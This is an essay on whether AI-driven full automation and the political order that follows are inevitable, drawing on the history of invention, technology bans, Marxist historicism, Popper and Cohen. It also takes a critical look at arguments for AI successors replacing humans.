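Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a single inventor rarely decides whether an invention appears, but it is weaker evidence about what whole societies can refuse. Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and hoped to sell to similar customers, so their arriving at the same invention doesn't show what happens when most people would rather not have it. The sample is also incomplete, because historians can count inventions made by one or two people but not the ones that nobody made.

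Civilizations that developed separately are a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and their ancestors had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Europeans irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids, used money and the number zero, and lived under kings with tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem, and that societies find it.

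They also list the wheel among the things that separate civilizations invented, but it is a poor example. As Drago points out, the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but had no carts. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and carried their goods along them without wheels. Historians usually explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago is unconvinced, because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. *No True Scotland*, an essay on paths that technology didn't take, collects surprising cases of this kind and concludes that there are more possible branches than we would naively assume.

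The llama example doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, who could reply that a cart is only a modest improvement without oxen to pull it. Their firmest claim is about technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this reply makes the theory impossible to disprove, because whenever a society does without a technology, determinists can say its advantages must not have been overwhelming. To avoid this, determinists need to say in advance which advantages count. They can do this for AI, since a machine that does any job for less than a living wage would have about as large an economic advantage as anyone could describe. Drago's objection therefore weakens their account of history more than their forecast about AI.

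Timing is a bigger problem. Even if the Aztecs and the Spanish were developing toward the same technologies, in 1519 only the Spanish had steel weapons, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, which helped decide who would rule Mexico. A theory that treats a gap of that size as a detail may be right about the long run of civilization but of little use for predicting the next fifty years.

### How competition punishes refusal

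Simultaneous invention explains why technologies appear, but people sometimes choose not to use an invention. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism to explain why they can't always make that choice.

Suppose three neighboring countries can all build factories, but most people in all three dislike factory work. Two of the countries build them anyway, grow richer, and can equip larger armies. The third can copy its neighbors, or it can hold out and lose trade, and perhaps territory, until it has little influence. A century later, there will be factories almost everywhere, whatever the third country chose. Each government made a real choice, but competition eliminated the societies that refused or pressured them into building factories too.

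Historians who study a technology closely tend to find people arguing about it and altering its design, while those who look at several centuries at once see the same machines spreading across the world. Dafoe argues that both sides of this old dispute can be right, because competition takes time to work and leaves people plenty of freedom in the meantime.

There is some evidence that stronger competition between states speeds up the adoption of new technology. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that this happens because countries adopt technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Japan is a familiar example. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, but American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation the country was industrializing rapidly.

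*Rise of the War Machines*, a statistical study of preindustrial societies over almost 10,000 years, found that military technology changed with the size of the world's population, the connections between regions, and earlier advances such as ironworking and horse riding. A particular state's population, territory, and sophistication of government made little difference. We would expect roughly this pattern if rulers had little say over which weapons they ended up with. But weapons are the technology most exposed to competition, so the result may not extend to nonmilitary technology.

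The mechanism also works only when there are rivals, the technology benefits those who adopt it, and the rivals can't agree to abstain together. The Amish have avoided many modern machines for generations without being conquered, because they live in a country whose army uses the latest equipment.

Agreement between rivals matters most for AI. Governments are bad at reaching it today, but their ability to act together has changed before and could change again, perhaps with AI's help. So a forecast that nobody will stop AI is partly a forecast about diplomacy, and so is Sutton's premise that humanity has no single point of view.

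The usual reply is that if America stops, China won't. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, answers that if Americans can see that superintelligence would be catastrophic, the Chinese government can see it too, and neither side wants to destroy itself. This is a good answer if both governments believe superintelligence would be catastrophic. If one of them puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent and thinks the winner will lead the world, it may well decide to race. The argument about inevitability therefore depends on a prior argument about how dangerous superintelligence is, which history can't settle.

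### Bans that failed and bans that held

Barnett and colleagues list bans that failed. Catholic monarchs in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored the printing press, but they couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

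In all three cases the technology already existed, and the government was trying to stop other people from copying it. A finished AI model is similarly easy to copy because it is a computer file. Training a new frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes enormous, expensive facilities that are hard to hide. The encryption case is therefore strong evidence about whether governments can recall a leaked model, but much weaker evidence about whether they can prevent the next one.

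The list also leaves out bans that worked for a long time, which biases it toward the conclusion that bans fail. China, for example, kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for centuries, even though silk was valuable enough for traders to carry it across Asia.

Barnett and colleagues discuss two cases that seem to count against their argument. The first is nuclear power, which regulation nearly ended in the United States. They reply that it was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. That seems right, but Drago notes that people sometimes have to create a good substitute. Wind and solar power were once far too expensive to replace fossil fuels. Governments and investors supported them through the unprofitable years because of the damage that fossil fuels were doing, and wind and solar now compete on price. Drago hopes that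 AI systems that help people work could similarly become good enough to compete with systems that replace workers, but admits that this is speculative. The cleaning robots in Mechanize's essay are a reason for doubt, because a system that helps people work is only useful if a person is still doing the job.

Human cloning is the harder case because no other technology does the same thing. Barnett and colleagues respond that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. So we can learn "relatively little" from the world's restraint on cloning about technologies that bring quick benefits.

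This distinction is reasonable, but one generation is a long time. A person who wants to postpone full automation would be delighted with thirty years, which would cover most of a working life and several changes of government. Barnett and colleagues treat such a delay as a small exception because they are asking where history ends up, while most people who argue about AI policy are concerned with the nearer future.

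Both sides of the debate cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues take them as evidence that countries will build a weapon with no equal despite international efforts to limit it. Borretti points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted nuclear weapons too, and that their spread would have looked far more inevitable then than superintelligence does now. Nine countries have them today. Control has worked rather well if it means that most of the countries that could build the bomb don't, although it failed in 1945 if it means that nobody ever builds it.

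Anyone forecasting a political order needs to specify whether they are predicting that a technology will exist or how many states will have it. A world with nine nuclear powers has the same technology as a world with fifty, but life in the two would be different.

### Inevitable by when?

Borretti's main objection is that "inevitable" sets no date. Over a long enough period almost anything will happen, including human extinction, so it is easy to go from a claim about the distant future to advice about the present without noticing the gap. Humans probably won't be the most intelligent beings a million years from now, but that is no reason to build superintelligence today, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die today.

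Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone might say, for example, that human-level AI is 5-inevitable and that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. The notation is useful because forecasters who state n have to give evidence that fits that timescale. The example of the Aztecs and the Spanish may be relevant to a claim where n is 1,000, but it is almost irrelevant where n is 10, because the outcome then depends on chip factories, research budgets and the next few elections.

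Borretti thinks the short-term claims are false because so few organizations can push AI forward. Borretti counts two companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars for modest advances and keep hiring each other's staff. Two seems too low, since Borretti also describes researchers moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and includes China in the race. But even a dozen companies would be far fewer than the number of printers in sixteenth-century Europe. Skilled people are scarce too. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another five hundred million.

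This concentration is limited evidence that AI isn't inevitable. It means a determined government would know whom to target, but not that any government will want to intervene. The cost of matching today's best models will also fall as chips and methods improve, so concentration is a better argument against "within ten years, whatever anyone does" than against "eventually".

Borretti also argues that economic value doesn't make a technology unstoppable, since rich countries routinely forbid valuable things. They have regulated nuclear power almost out of existence and made it slow and difficult to build a house. This is a fair point about what governments can do, but it is less persuasive as a prediction, because the same countries have let AI companies grow very quickly.

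A different objection is that history sometimes depends on one or two people. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If either man had decided differently, there might be no AI industry today.

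The cases of Petrov and Arkhipov are enough to refute the claim that the future is the same whatever anyone does. But a determinist can easily repair the claim by adding "unless there is a nuclear war". The two cases don't help much against the revised claim, because neither man was directing how technology developed.

Some of Drago's examples come closer to showing that people's choices can change the outcome. Google's researchers published the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. It then released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That may be an overestimate, since Hall and Héroult's independent discovery of the same process suggests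 that somebody else would have found a similar design before long. But even a five-year shift would determine whether a claim about 2035 comes true.

### A test of control in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two powerful models from the AI company Anthropic. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) attributes the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

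A single directive made two of the world's leading models unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody has the power to hold AI back. But the order covered the use of finished models, left Anthropic free to train new ones, and ended quickly. Barnett and colleagues, who accept that governments can delay a technology, could say they predicted exactly this. The episode is strong evidence that a government can interrupt AI, but almost no evidence about whether it would keep doing so for years while rivals caught up and customers complained.

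### Why forecasters disagree

If the evidence is this mixed, why are some forecasters so confident? Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the disagreement is mostly philosophical. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is only likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead, while weak skeptics make long-range predictions of their own but disagree about how fast technology will grow or which models to use. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions that technical knowledge can't settle:

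- Can something that isn't biological be intelligent, and could we tell?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation keep accelerating, or will it level off?

Past forecasts should make both camps cautious about the third question. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded that progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted a curve that flattens out to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent and still rising.

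Fisher and Severini conclude that the strong transformationalist has a heavy burden, which includes showing that progress will certainly continue at an exponential rate. People who predict a sudden explosion of intelligence do have to show this, but Mechanize does not. Its forecast requires only that machines keep getting better and cheaper until they can do nearly everything, and steady progress would also reach that point, but later. The question about biological intelligence also matters less for jobs than for philosophy, because an employer can replace an accountant with a program whether or not the program truly understands tax law.

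Fisher and Severini are more convincing on how far ahead we can predict. The economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead, and a lasting political order would, by definition, exist mostly beyond that limit.

Fisher and Severini also argue that the belief that general AI is coming drives the race to build it, because people who hold that belief have a strong reason to get there first. If general AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. But people can change their minds, so an outcome that depends on what they believe is not bound to happen no matter what they do.

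### From machines to a political order

If all these doubts are mistaken and machines will be able to do virtually every job by some definite date, what kind of society will follow?

Karl Marx made the best-known claim that technology determines the form of society when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. The hand-mill example now looks doubtful. The sociologist MacKenzie notes that work by the historian Marc Bloch suggests feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills. They preferred large water mills, where it was easier to make the peasants pay.

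Heilbroner tested Marx's claim that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He was sympathetic to Marx and thought technology does impose a pattern on working life. Medieval milling needed craftsmen who could work at home in their own hours, while a steam-powered factory needed a large group of less skilled workers in one place, keeping pace with the machinery, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. Heilbroner suggested that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*.

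He then made his own forecast in 1967, that computers would surely bring the technician and the bureaucrat, though nobody could yet say whether they would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar". This has held up well. The United States and China both have computers everywhere and plenty of technicians and bureaucrats, and both are now building advanced AI, but the United States has competing parties while a single party governs China.

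Heilbroner also warned against attributing too much of the change in work to machines. Typewriters had little to do with women taking office jobs in Japan, although engineers used to say that the typewriter had brought women into offices. He called his position "soft determinism", meaning that technology strongly influences society but doesn't determine everything.

A determinist might answer that the steam engine is a poor comparison. Capitalists and commissars both needed workers, so neither could ignore them completely. AI could remove that need, and then the political differences might disappear as well. This is the best reason to think the future will be less varied than the past.

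A government funded by oil doesn't need most of its citizens' labor, so it is the closest example we have to a government funded by AI. Oil wealth often goes with bad government, a pattern economists call the resource curse. But Norway is a democracy and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, though both grew rich on oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil. If AI works similarly, the political order that follows will depend heavily on which institutions are in place when it arrives. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and taxpayers. Even so, it suggests a strong tendency toward bad government, with exceptions that seem to have causes people can influence.

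Keller takes a determinist view of technology in *Water Above the Ocean*. Rice farmers have to share and coordinate irrigation with their neighbors, while a family can grow wheat alone, and studies have linked this difference to lasting differences between societies. Farming with heavy plows rewards physical strength, and Keller argues that it produced more patriarchal societies than farming with hoes. Anyone who accepts these claims should expect AI to change politics a great deal.

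Keller does expect it and, like Garfinkel, worries about governments that no longer need their citizens' work. Citizens would then live well only if their rulers were kind or they had some source of power other than labor, and Keller would not rely on either. So a reader can accept Mechanize's determinism, take it more seriously than Mechanize does, and reach a much gloomier forecast.

Keller also disputes how much determinism implies. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. Keller replies that much of the world's water is nowhere near the bottom. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for over a million years. Similarly, Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult, long after democracy was supposed to have replaced such monarchies.

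Even when the endpoint is fixed, the route can matter a great deal. Keller thinks the British Empire was bound to break up, because governing it from a small island cost too much. But America left early by fighting a war, Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and millions driven from their homes. All four became independent, but India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbors.

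The determinist's best remaining argument is that competition will eventually remove political orders that spend resources on people they don't need, as it removed countries without factories. This claim is more about selection among institutions than about machines, and it needs its own evidence. Heilbroner thought determinism was a feature of a particular period. Machines seemed to drive history under "high capitalism and low socialism" because societies had learned to produce rapid technical change before they had learned to direct it. On this view, whether technology fixes the outcome is partly up to societies.

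### Multiplying the steps

A forecast of a political order has several steps, and small doubts about each of them add up. Here is a version of the forecast that the owners of capital will rule:

1. By 2045, machines will be able to do virtually every job more cheaply than people.
2. If so, governments will allow those machines to take over most work.
3. If so, a small group of private owners will hold nearly all of the machines.
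4. If so, that group will keep its power for centuries.

Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure of line 1, and 90 percent sure of each later line given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. At 80 percent for each line, it falls to about 41 percent, so the forecaster should think the whole sequence is more likely false than true, even though each line is very likely given the ones before it. To be 95 percent sure of all four, the forecaster would need to be almost 99 percent sure of each.

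This kind of arithmetic is easy to abuse. A critic can split any forecast into twenty steps, assign 90 percent to each, and get a total of 12 percent, which is too low if some steps are nearly certain once the others have happened. There may also be more than one way to reach the same social order. The state might own the machines at first and sell them to a few families later, which would make line 3 false for a while but still end in oligarchy. The four lines therefore support a probability of at least 66 percent.

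The calculation is most useful for showing where more evidence would help. Hall, Héroult and the failed encryption ban are relevant to lines 1 and 2, but not to line 3, which depends on tax law and who buys the shares, or to line 4, which requires a few families to keep power through centuries of technological change.

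## If an order is inevitable, does that make it good?

Suppose the forecasts are right. Machines will do virtually every job by 2045, a few hundred families will own the machines, and nothing anyone does now can stop those families from ruling permanently. Would their rule be good?

Hardly anyone would say that an order is good because it is inevitable. But a little over a century ago, the leading theorists of some of Europe's largest political parties taught that socialism was bound to come, and several thought it unscientific to add a moral argument for it. Much of the best writing on this question is therefore about Marxism.

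### Present might and future might

The Great Ideas (2022) printed a short version of the Marxist forecast. Workers do the producing, so they can halt the economy by striking together, and they are the overwhelming majority. Once they realize this and organize, they are bound to defeat the owners of industry. This forecast is only about who is stronger, so someone could believe all of it and still think that the workers deserved to lose.

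In *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, Popper (1945) attacked the use of such forecasts as moral guides. His main target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws that lead to an inevitable end.

Popper began with a doctrine he called moral positivism, which holds that the only moral standard is the one already in force, so whoever has power is right. People who want to change society reject this doctrine because it rules out any moral criticism of the existing order. Popper pointed out that historicists who take their morality from the future apply the same doctrine to a later order. If the standards of the coming order decide what is right, nobody can morally criticize that order either, whether it arrives tomorrow or in 500 years. "Coming might is right" is therefore no better than "might is right". Radicals often accuse conservatives of siding with the powerful out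 of cowardice, and Popper thought conservatives could make the same accusation against moral futurists, who side with the rulers of tomorrow.

Popper added that the present is the future of the past. Suppose a moral futurist in 1842 believed that the great powers of 1942 would be in the right. Germany controlled most of Europe in 1942, so the futurist would have had to side with Hitler. The futurist could reply that only the final outcome counts, and that 1942 wasn't the end of the story. But as Popper noted, none of us will live to see the final outcome. It would also be hard to recognize if we did, so this standard can't help people who have to act now.

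### Deciding whether to join the winners

Popper also considered a person who foresees which side will win a conflict. An example is a bank clerk in 1900 who has read Marx and is convinced that the workers will defeat the owners. He thinks resisting them would be as futile as resisting gravity, so he joins them and adopts their morality. He believes he has made no moral choice, because he has only followed the science.

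Popper's answer is that the clerk did make a moral choice. Everything he learned from Marx is compatible with defending the owners to the last, or with staying at the bank and keeping out of it. To get from the forecast to joining the workers he needs a rule. Easson (1976), in *An Examination of Sir Karl Popper’s Political Philosophy*, quotes Popper's wording of it: "Help to bring about the inevitable!" With the rule written in, the clerk's reasoning is:

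1. The workers will win.
2. People should help to bring about the inevitable.
3. Therefore, the clerk should help the workers to win.

There is little reason to accept line 2. In the summer of 1940, many French officials expected Germany to win the war, and they had good reason to. By this rule, they had a duty to help Germany. Their forecast turned out to be false, but even if Germany had won, collaborating would have been wrong, and the people who joined the Resistance expecting to lose would not have been making a moral mistake.

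The clerk might have a better reason. If the workers are sure to win, a long struggle only adds to the dead, and he could join them to shorten it. Marx wrote of lessening the "birth pangs" of the new society. This is a real moral argument, with the bridge premise that people should prevent useless suffering. But it supports only a quick end to the struggle, not the order that follows, and it would justify surrendering to a conqueror just as well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper also worried that planners who regard misery as an inevitable stage on the way to utopia become indifferent to the misery they cause.

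### Did Popper misread Marx?

Marxists complained that Popper had attacked a theory they did not hold. *Historical Laws* (1959), by the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, accused him of "constructing" a theory to attack instead of criticizing Marx's. Marx, for example, never called socialism an ideal society or treated central planning as its distinguishing feature. *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (1968), by the British communist Cornforth, compared Marxists to Alice at the Mad Hatter's tea party, because whatever they said, Popper told them what they meant.

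Marx can be quoted both for and against historical inevitability. In *Capital* he wrote of tendencies working "with iron necessity towards inevitable results", but Easson cites an 1880 letter in which Marx told the English socialist H. M. Hyndman that his party considered an English revolution possible but not necessary. Easson also finds Popper inconsistent for calling Marxism the purest form of historicism while praising Marx's analysis of how class position shapes what people do, which doesn't depend on laws of destiny. In Popper's favor, Easson notes that many Marxists of the 1930s and 1940s did preach determinism, and that Popper didn't have access to Marx's early writings.

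Popper argued that Marx condemned capitalism on moral grounds, because wealth gave its owners power over other people and the system resembled slavery. Popper's best defense is that he never accused Marx of admiring winners simply for winning. He objected to the moral doctrine that Marx's theory seemed to justify. If the critics are right that Marx held no such doctrine, moral futurism has lost its most famous supporter, but Popper's argument against it is no weaker.

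Even Cornforth's argument supports Popper on this point. He compares Marx's laws to the laws of thermodynamics, which limit what engineers can build. Just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, nobody, in his view, can use all the resources of modern technology for human welfare while keeping capitalist ownership. But engineers who know thermodynamics still have to decide which engine to build, and whether to build one at all. Cornforth's answer for socialists is their aim of ending exploitation, a bridge premise that he lists separately from the theory.

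Marx was reluctant to say openly that capitalism was wrong. Acton (1955), in *Marxist Ethics*, traces this partly to the French socialist Charles Fourier, who despised "moralism", the lazy habit of condemning social evils without studying their causes. There is some sense in this, since telling employers that they have a duty not to dismiss anyone won't end unemployment, which often ruins employers too. But people have to think unemployment is bad before they look for a cure.

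The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* reprints a passage that compares Marx's ideal scientist to a weather forecaster on a ship. The forecaster can't steer, but can warn the passengers about a storm that threatens to take the ship off the right course, and "the right course was of course the left!" The joke is also a serious objection, because a weather report doesn't include a destination and the forecaster must have chosen one on other grounds.

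A writer in the World Socialist Movement's *The Critics Criticised* defends Marx differently, saying that he judged people by the standards of their own time, not an absolute scale. Eighteenth-century slave owners, for instance, did not think they were wicked. This view does not support moral futurism. If people should be judged by the standards of their own time, then people alive now should be judged by today's standards, not by those of whoever wins in 2100.

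### The dispute among Marxists

Marxists had been arguing about this among themselves for decades before Popper. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democratic Party, called the fall of capitalism unavoidable in his commentary on the party's 1891 program. He added that it wouldn't happen without the workers' help, but he thought economic conditions would drive them to rise up.

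In 1896 the legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler objected that nobody founds a party to bring about a lunar eclipse, so it makes no sense to found one to bring about an inevitable revolution. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that human action would help cause a revolution but doesn't help cause an eclipse. He was right, so a socialist party need not be pointless. But a worker who knows that joining would help bring about the revolution still has to decide whether to join.

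In *Ethics and the Materialist Conception of History* (1906), Kautsky accepted that the socialist movement needed a moral ideal, because indignation at exploitation gives workers the will to fight. But he thought the ideal had no place in scientific socialism, which studies the laws of social development.

Several philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant thought this left out the moral reasons for socialism. Kant had taught that people must treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Hermann Cohen argued that this made Kant the true founder of German socialism, since an economy that treats workers merely as means breaks the rule. Karl Vorländer, who tried to combine Kant with Marx, held that Marx could explain how socialism would come about but not why anyone should want it. Their moral case for socialism did not depend on how likely it was. Kautsky answered that Kant's ethics was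 itself a product of its time, a protest against feudal privilege. He may have been right about its origins, but a principle that people first used against feudal lords can also apply to factory owners.

Hilferding, an Austrian economist and orthodox Marxist, believed that capitalism was heading for socialism. But in *Finance Capital* (1910), he wrote that recognizing a necessity is neither a value judgment nor a guide to action. Someone convinced that socialism will triumph may still join the fight against it. Hilferding thought the most dangerous opponents were those who had learned from Marxism, because they understood what they were fighting.

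Hilferding concedes here what Popper would demand 35 years later. But he went too far when he claimed that the practice of Marxism is as free of value judgments as its theory. An economist can describe where capitalism is going without approving of it, but workers who go on strike judge that their aim is worth the lost wages. Hilferding said Marxism appeals to workers because it promises their class victory. That may be why they liked the theory, but it doesn't show that they ought to win.

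Believing in inevitability also made moral argument look like a waste of time. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, described this in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). Because Marxists thought equality was inevitable as well as right, they put little effort into showing that it was right. When Cohen stopped believing that equality was inevitable, he had to work out why he wanted it.

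### A doctor's prognosis

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made a forecast much like Hilferding's, but without sympathy for the outcome. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he wrote that he did not think capitalism could survive, because he expected its own success to destroy it. Large firms would turn innovation into routine work for teams of specialists, leaving entrepreneurs with nothing to do, and a growing class of intellectuals would turn the public against a system that nobody felt much loyalty to.

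Schumpeter predicted socialism but did not recommend it. He compared himself to a doctor, who can predict that a patient will soon die without wanting it to happen. He wrote that a person can hate socialism and still foresee it.

A doctor who is certain that a patient will die can relieve the pain, tell the family, and try to give the patient another month. None of this means the doctor approves of the death. In much the same way, L Rudolf L can act on a forecast of rule by the owners of capital without approving of it.

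Schumpeter also stressed how little people could infer from his forecast of socialism, which he defined as an economy in which a central authority controls production. He thought a socialist society could have an absolute ruler or a thoroughly democratic government, and could be devout or atheist, aristocratic or proletarian. Someone who knew only that socialism was coming would therefore have almost no idea whether to look forward to it, and the same is true of full automation.

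### Extinction and permanent tyranny

The boldest bridge premise for an endpoint argument is that whatever finally prevails is good. That premise has consequences that even the most enthusiastic forecasters would reject.

Suppose an engineered virus kills every human being, and no other intelligent life ever appears on Earth. If whatever finally prevails is good, then this outcome is good. A defender of that premise will probably reply that it applies only to social orders. Even so, the premise would imply that a social order is good if one family, with an army of robots and cameras in every room, rules everyone else by torture for as long as there are people.

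The defender could add that the people who live under the order must freely consent to it. Most readers would accept a premise like that, but only because of the consent. A society whose members all freely accept it has much in its favor, even if it collapses after ten years.

The premise also makes moral questions depend on accidents. Imagine a democracy and a dictatorship so evenly matched that either could win a war for control of the world. An earthquake wrecks the democracy's ports, and the dictatorship wins and rules from then on. The premise implies that dictatorship is the better system, but that democracy would have been better if the earthquake had wrecked the dictatorship's ports instead and the democracy had won.

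A defender might reply that these cases are impossible because evil orders always break down eventually. This reply replaces the claim that winning makes an order good with a claim about what sort of order can win. The most serious defense of endpoint arguments depends on a similar claim.

### If history is on the side of the good

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel held that reason governs the world and that world history is progress in the consciousness of freedom. Many religious believers hold that God is guiding history to a good end. Either belief can support a valid argument. Here is the religious version, applied to AI:

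1. God is guiding history to a final order that is good.
2. The final order will be a fully automated economy.
3. Therefore, a fully automated economy will be good.

Nobody who accepts lines 1 and 2 can consistently reject line 3. On this view a forecast is informative about value, which makes the view much better than plain moral futurism. But line 1 already contains the word "good", and believers accept it because of what they think about God. Evidence about chip prices or robot hands could not establish line 1.

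Believers can also reverse the argument. Suppose one reads a persuasive forecast that the final order will be a permanent tyranny. She will conclude that the forecast must be wrong, because God would not allow such an order. To reason like this she must already know that tyranny is bad, so she is using her moral beliefs to judge the forecast, not deriving them from it.

Forecasters would have trouble relying on Hegel anyway, because he thought philosophers could understand an age only as it was ending. In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right*, he wrote that the owl of Minerva takes flight only at dusk. On this view, a Hegelian might be able to explain in 2200 why full automation was a step toward freedom, but could not justifiably claim so now.

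Popper thought that the religious version was idolatry even by Christian standards. He argued that the history of mankind taught in schools is really the history of political power, which is mostly a record of "international crime and mass murder", and that calling God its author is therefore blasphemy. He quoted the Danish Christian philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who mocked Hegel as a horrid little professor who had seen the necessity of everything and was playing it on a barrel organ. Popper's objection is strong against people who see God's hand in every conquest, but weaker against a Christian who thinks that God will put things right in the end and has so far often let the wrong side win.

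Popper based moral standards on human decisions rather than on a meaning found in history. People are unequal in strength and talent, for example, but can decide to fight for equal rights, and they can never derive that decision from facts alone. But a moral futurist can likewise decide to back the winners. Popper can call that decision cowardly, but if standards are simply things people choose, it is hard to see how he could call it mistaken. A better argument against moral futurism would not depend on any view about where values come from.

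### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen's "Facts and Principles" (2003) asks what people commit themselves to when they hold a moral principle *because of* a fact. This differs from Hume's is-ought gap, which concerns what follows from facts alone. Cohen was a surprising person to raise the question, because in 1978 he had published a careful defense of Marx's claim that the growth of technology drives history.

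His example is the principle that people should keep their promises. If someone asks why you believe this, you might cite the fact that people can carry out their projects only if others keep promises to them. That fact presumably matters to you because you also think that people should help one another carry out their projects. This further principle doesn't depend on the fact about promises. If breaking promises turned out not to harm anyone's projects, you would lose your reason for keeping promises, but you could still believe that people should help one another.

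You might support the further principle with another fact, such as that people are happy only when they can pursue projects of their own. Then you need another principle to explain why happiness matters. Cohen argued that this can't continue forever, since nobody has an endless supply of principles behind the ones they state. It must therefore end with a principle that doesn't rest on any fact.

Barnett and colleagues support the principle that people should welcome full automation by claiming, perhaps correctly, that it will bring medical cures and abundance. This support relies on a further principle, roughly that people should welcome what makes lives longer and richer, which doesn't depend on any fact about automation.

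Suppose someone supports the same principle by saying that full automation is inevitable. Their argument needs a further principle, which has to be something like "people should welcome the inevitable". By Cohen's argument, anyone who relies on this further principle must hold it whether or not automation is inevitable. They therefore can't limit it to automation, and would also have to welcome influenza.

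A kinder argument for accepting the inevitable comes from the Stoics, who advised people not to torment themselves over what they cannot change. This is good advice for a woman whose father is dying of incurable cancer, but it is only about how to bear his death. She can stay calm when he dies and still think his death is a terrible loss. Likewise, someone could calmly accept full automation and still not know whether it is good.

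The philosopher David Miller objected that Cohen overlooked another way for facts to matter. Some facts create the circumstances in which a principle makes sense, rather than supporting the principle itself. For example, Hume argued in the eighteenth century that rules of property are useful only because goods are scarce. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need to say what belonged to whom. An economy fully automated by AI might come closer to such abundance than any earlier society, so a forecast of one might seem to make some very basic principles about fair shares irrelevant.

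Cohen's defenders can answer that the basic principle was always conditional: if goods are scarce, people should divide them fairly. That would still be true amid abundance, though it would apply to fewer goods. Political power and land by the sea would stay scarce in any case. If Miller is right and the principle would disappear, people would have no use for certain property rules once abundance arrived. It wouldn't follow that they ought to bring abundance about, or that it was good because it came.

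### The case for more valuable successors

The strongest argument for succession satisfies Cohen's test, because its supporters start from a principle about value. It can be put like this:

1. What makes a life valuable is what it contains, such as happiness, love and understanding, and not what the body is made of.
2. AIs could have far more of these things than humans, because they could live longer, think faster and suffer less.
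3. The same energy and materials would therefore produce more value in AI lives than in human ones.
4. People should put resources where they will produce the most value.
5. Therefore, people should let AIs take their place.

Line 1 is attractive because people have repeatedly decided over the last few centuries that some difference between groups, such as sex or race, matters much less than they had thought, and being made of silicon might be another such difference. Successionists can also point out that our human descendants in 10,000 years may be as unlike us as any AI, so it is unclear why we should care that they share our biology.

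Line 2 is the most uncertain. If AIs have no experiences, a universe with only AIs would contain no happiness, however clever they were. Handing them the world on a guess that they do have experiences would be an enormous risk.

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered giving 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds that benefit enormously from them, and the rest to humans. By the successionist's own measure, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Because AI could make the economy so large, humans might also find it nearly as good as keeping everything. So even if lines 1 to 4 are true, the argument might justify creating a great many happy AIs, but it gives only a tiny reason for leaving no humans.

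In a 2026 reply to the successionists, L Rudolf L separates two claims that they often combine: that AIs should make the decisions, and that a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be better than one with humans in it. He objects that both claims treat value as something abstract and separate from the human lives in which people first found it.

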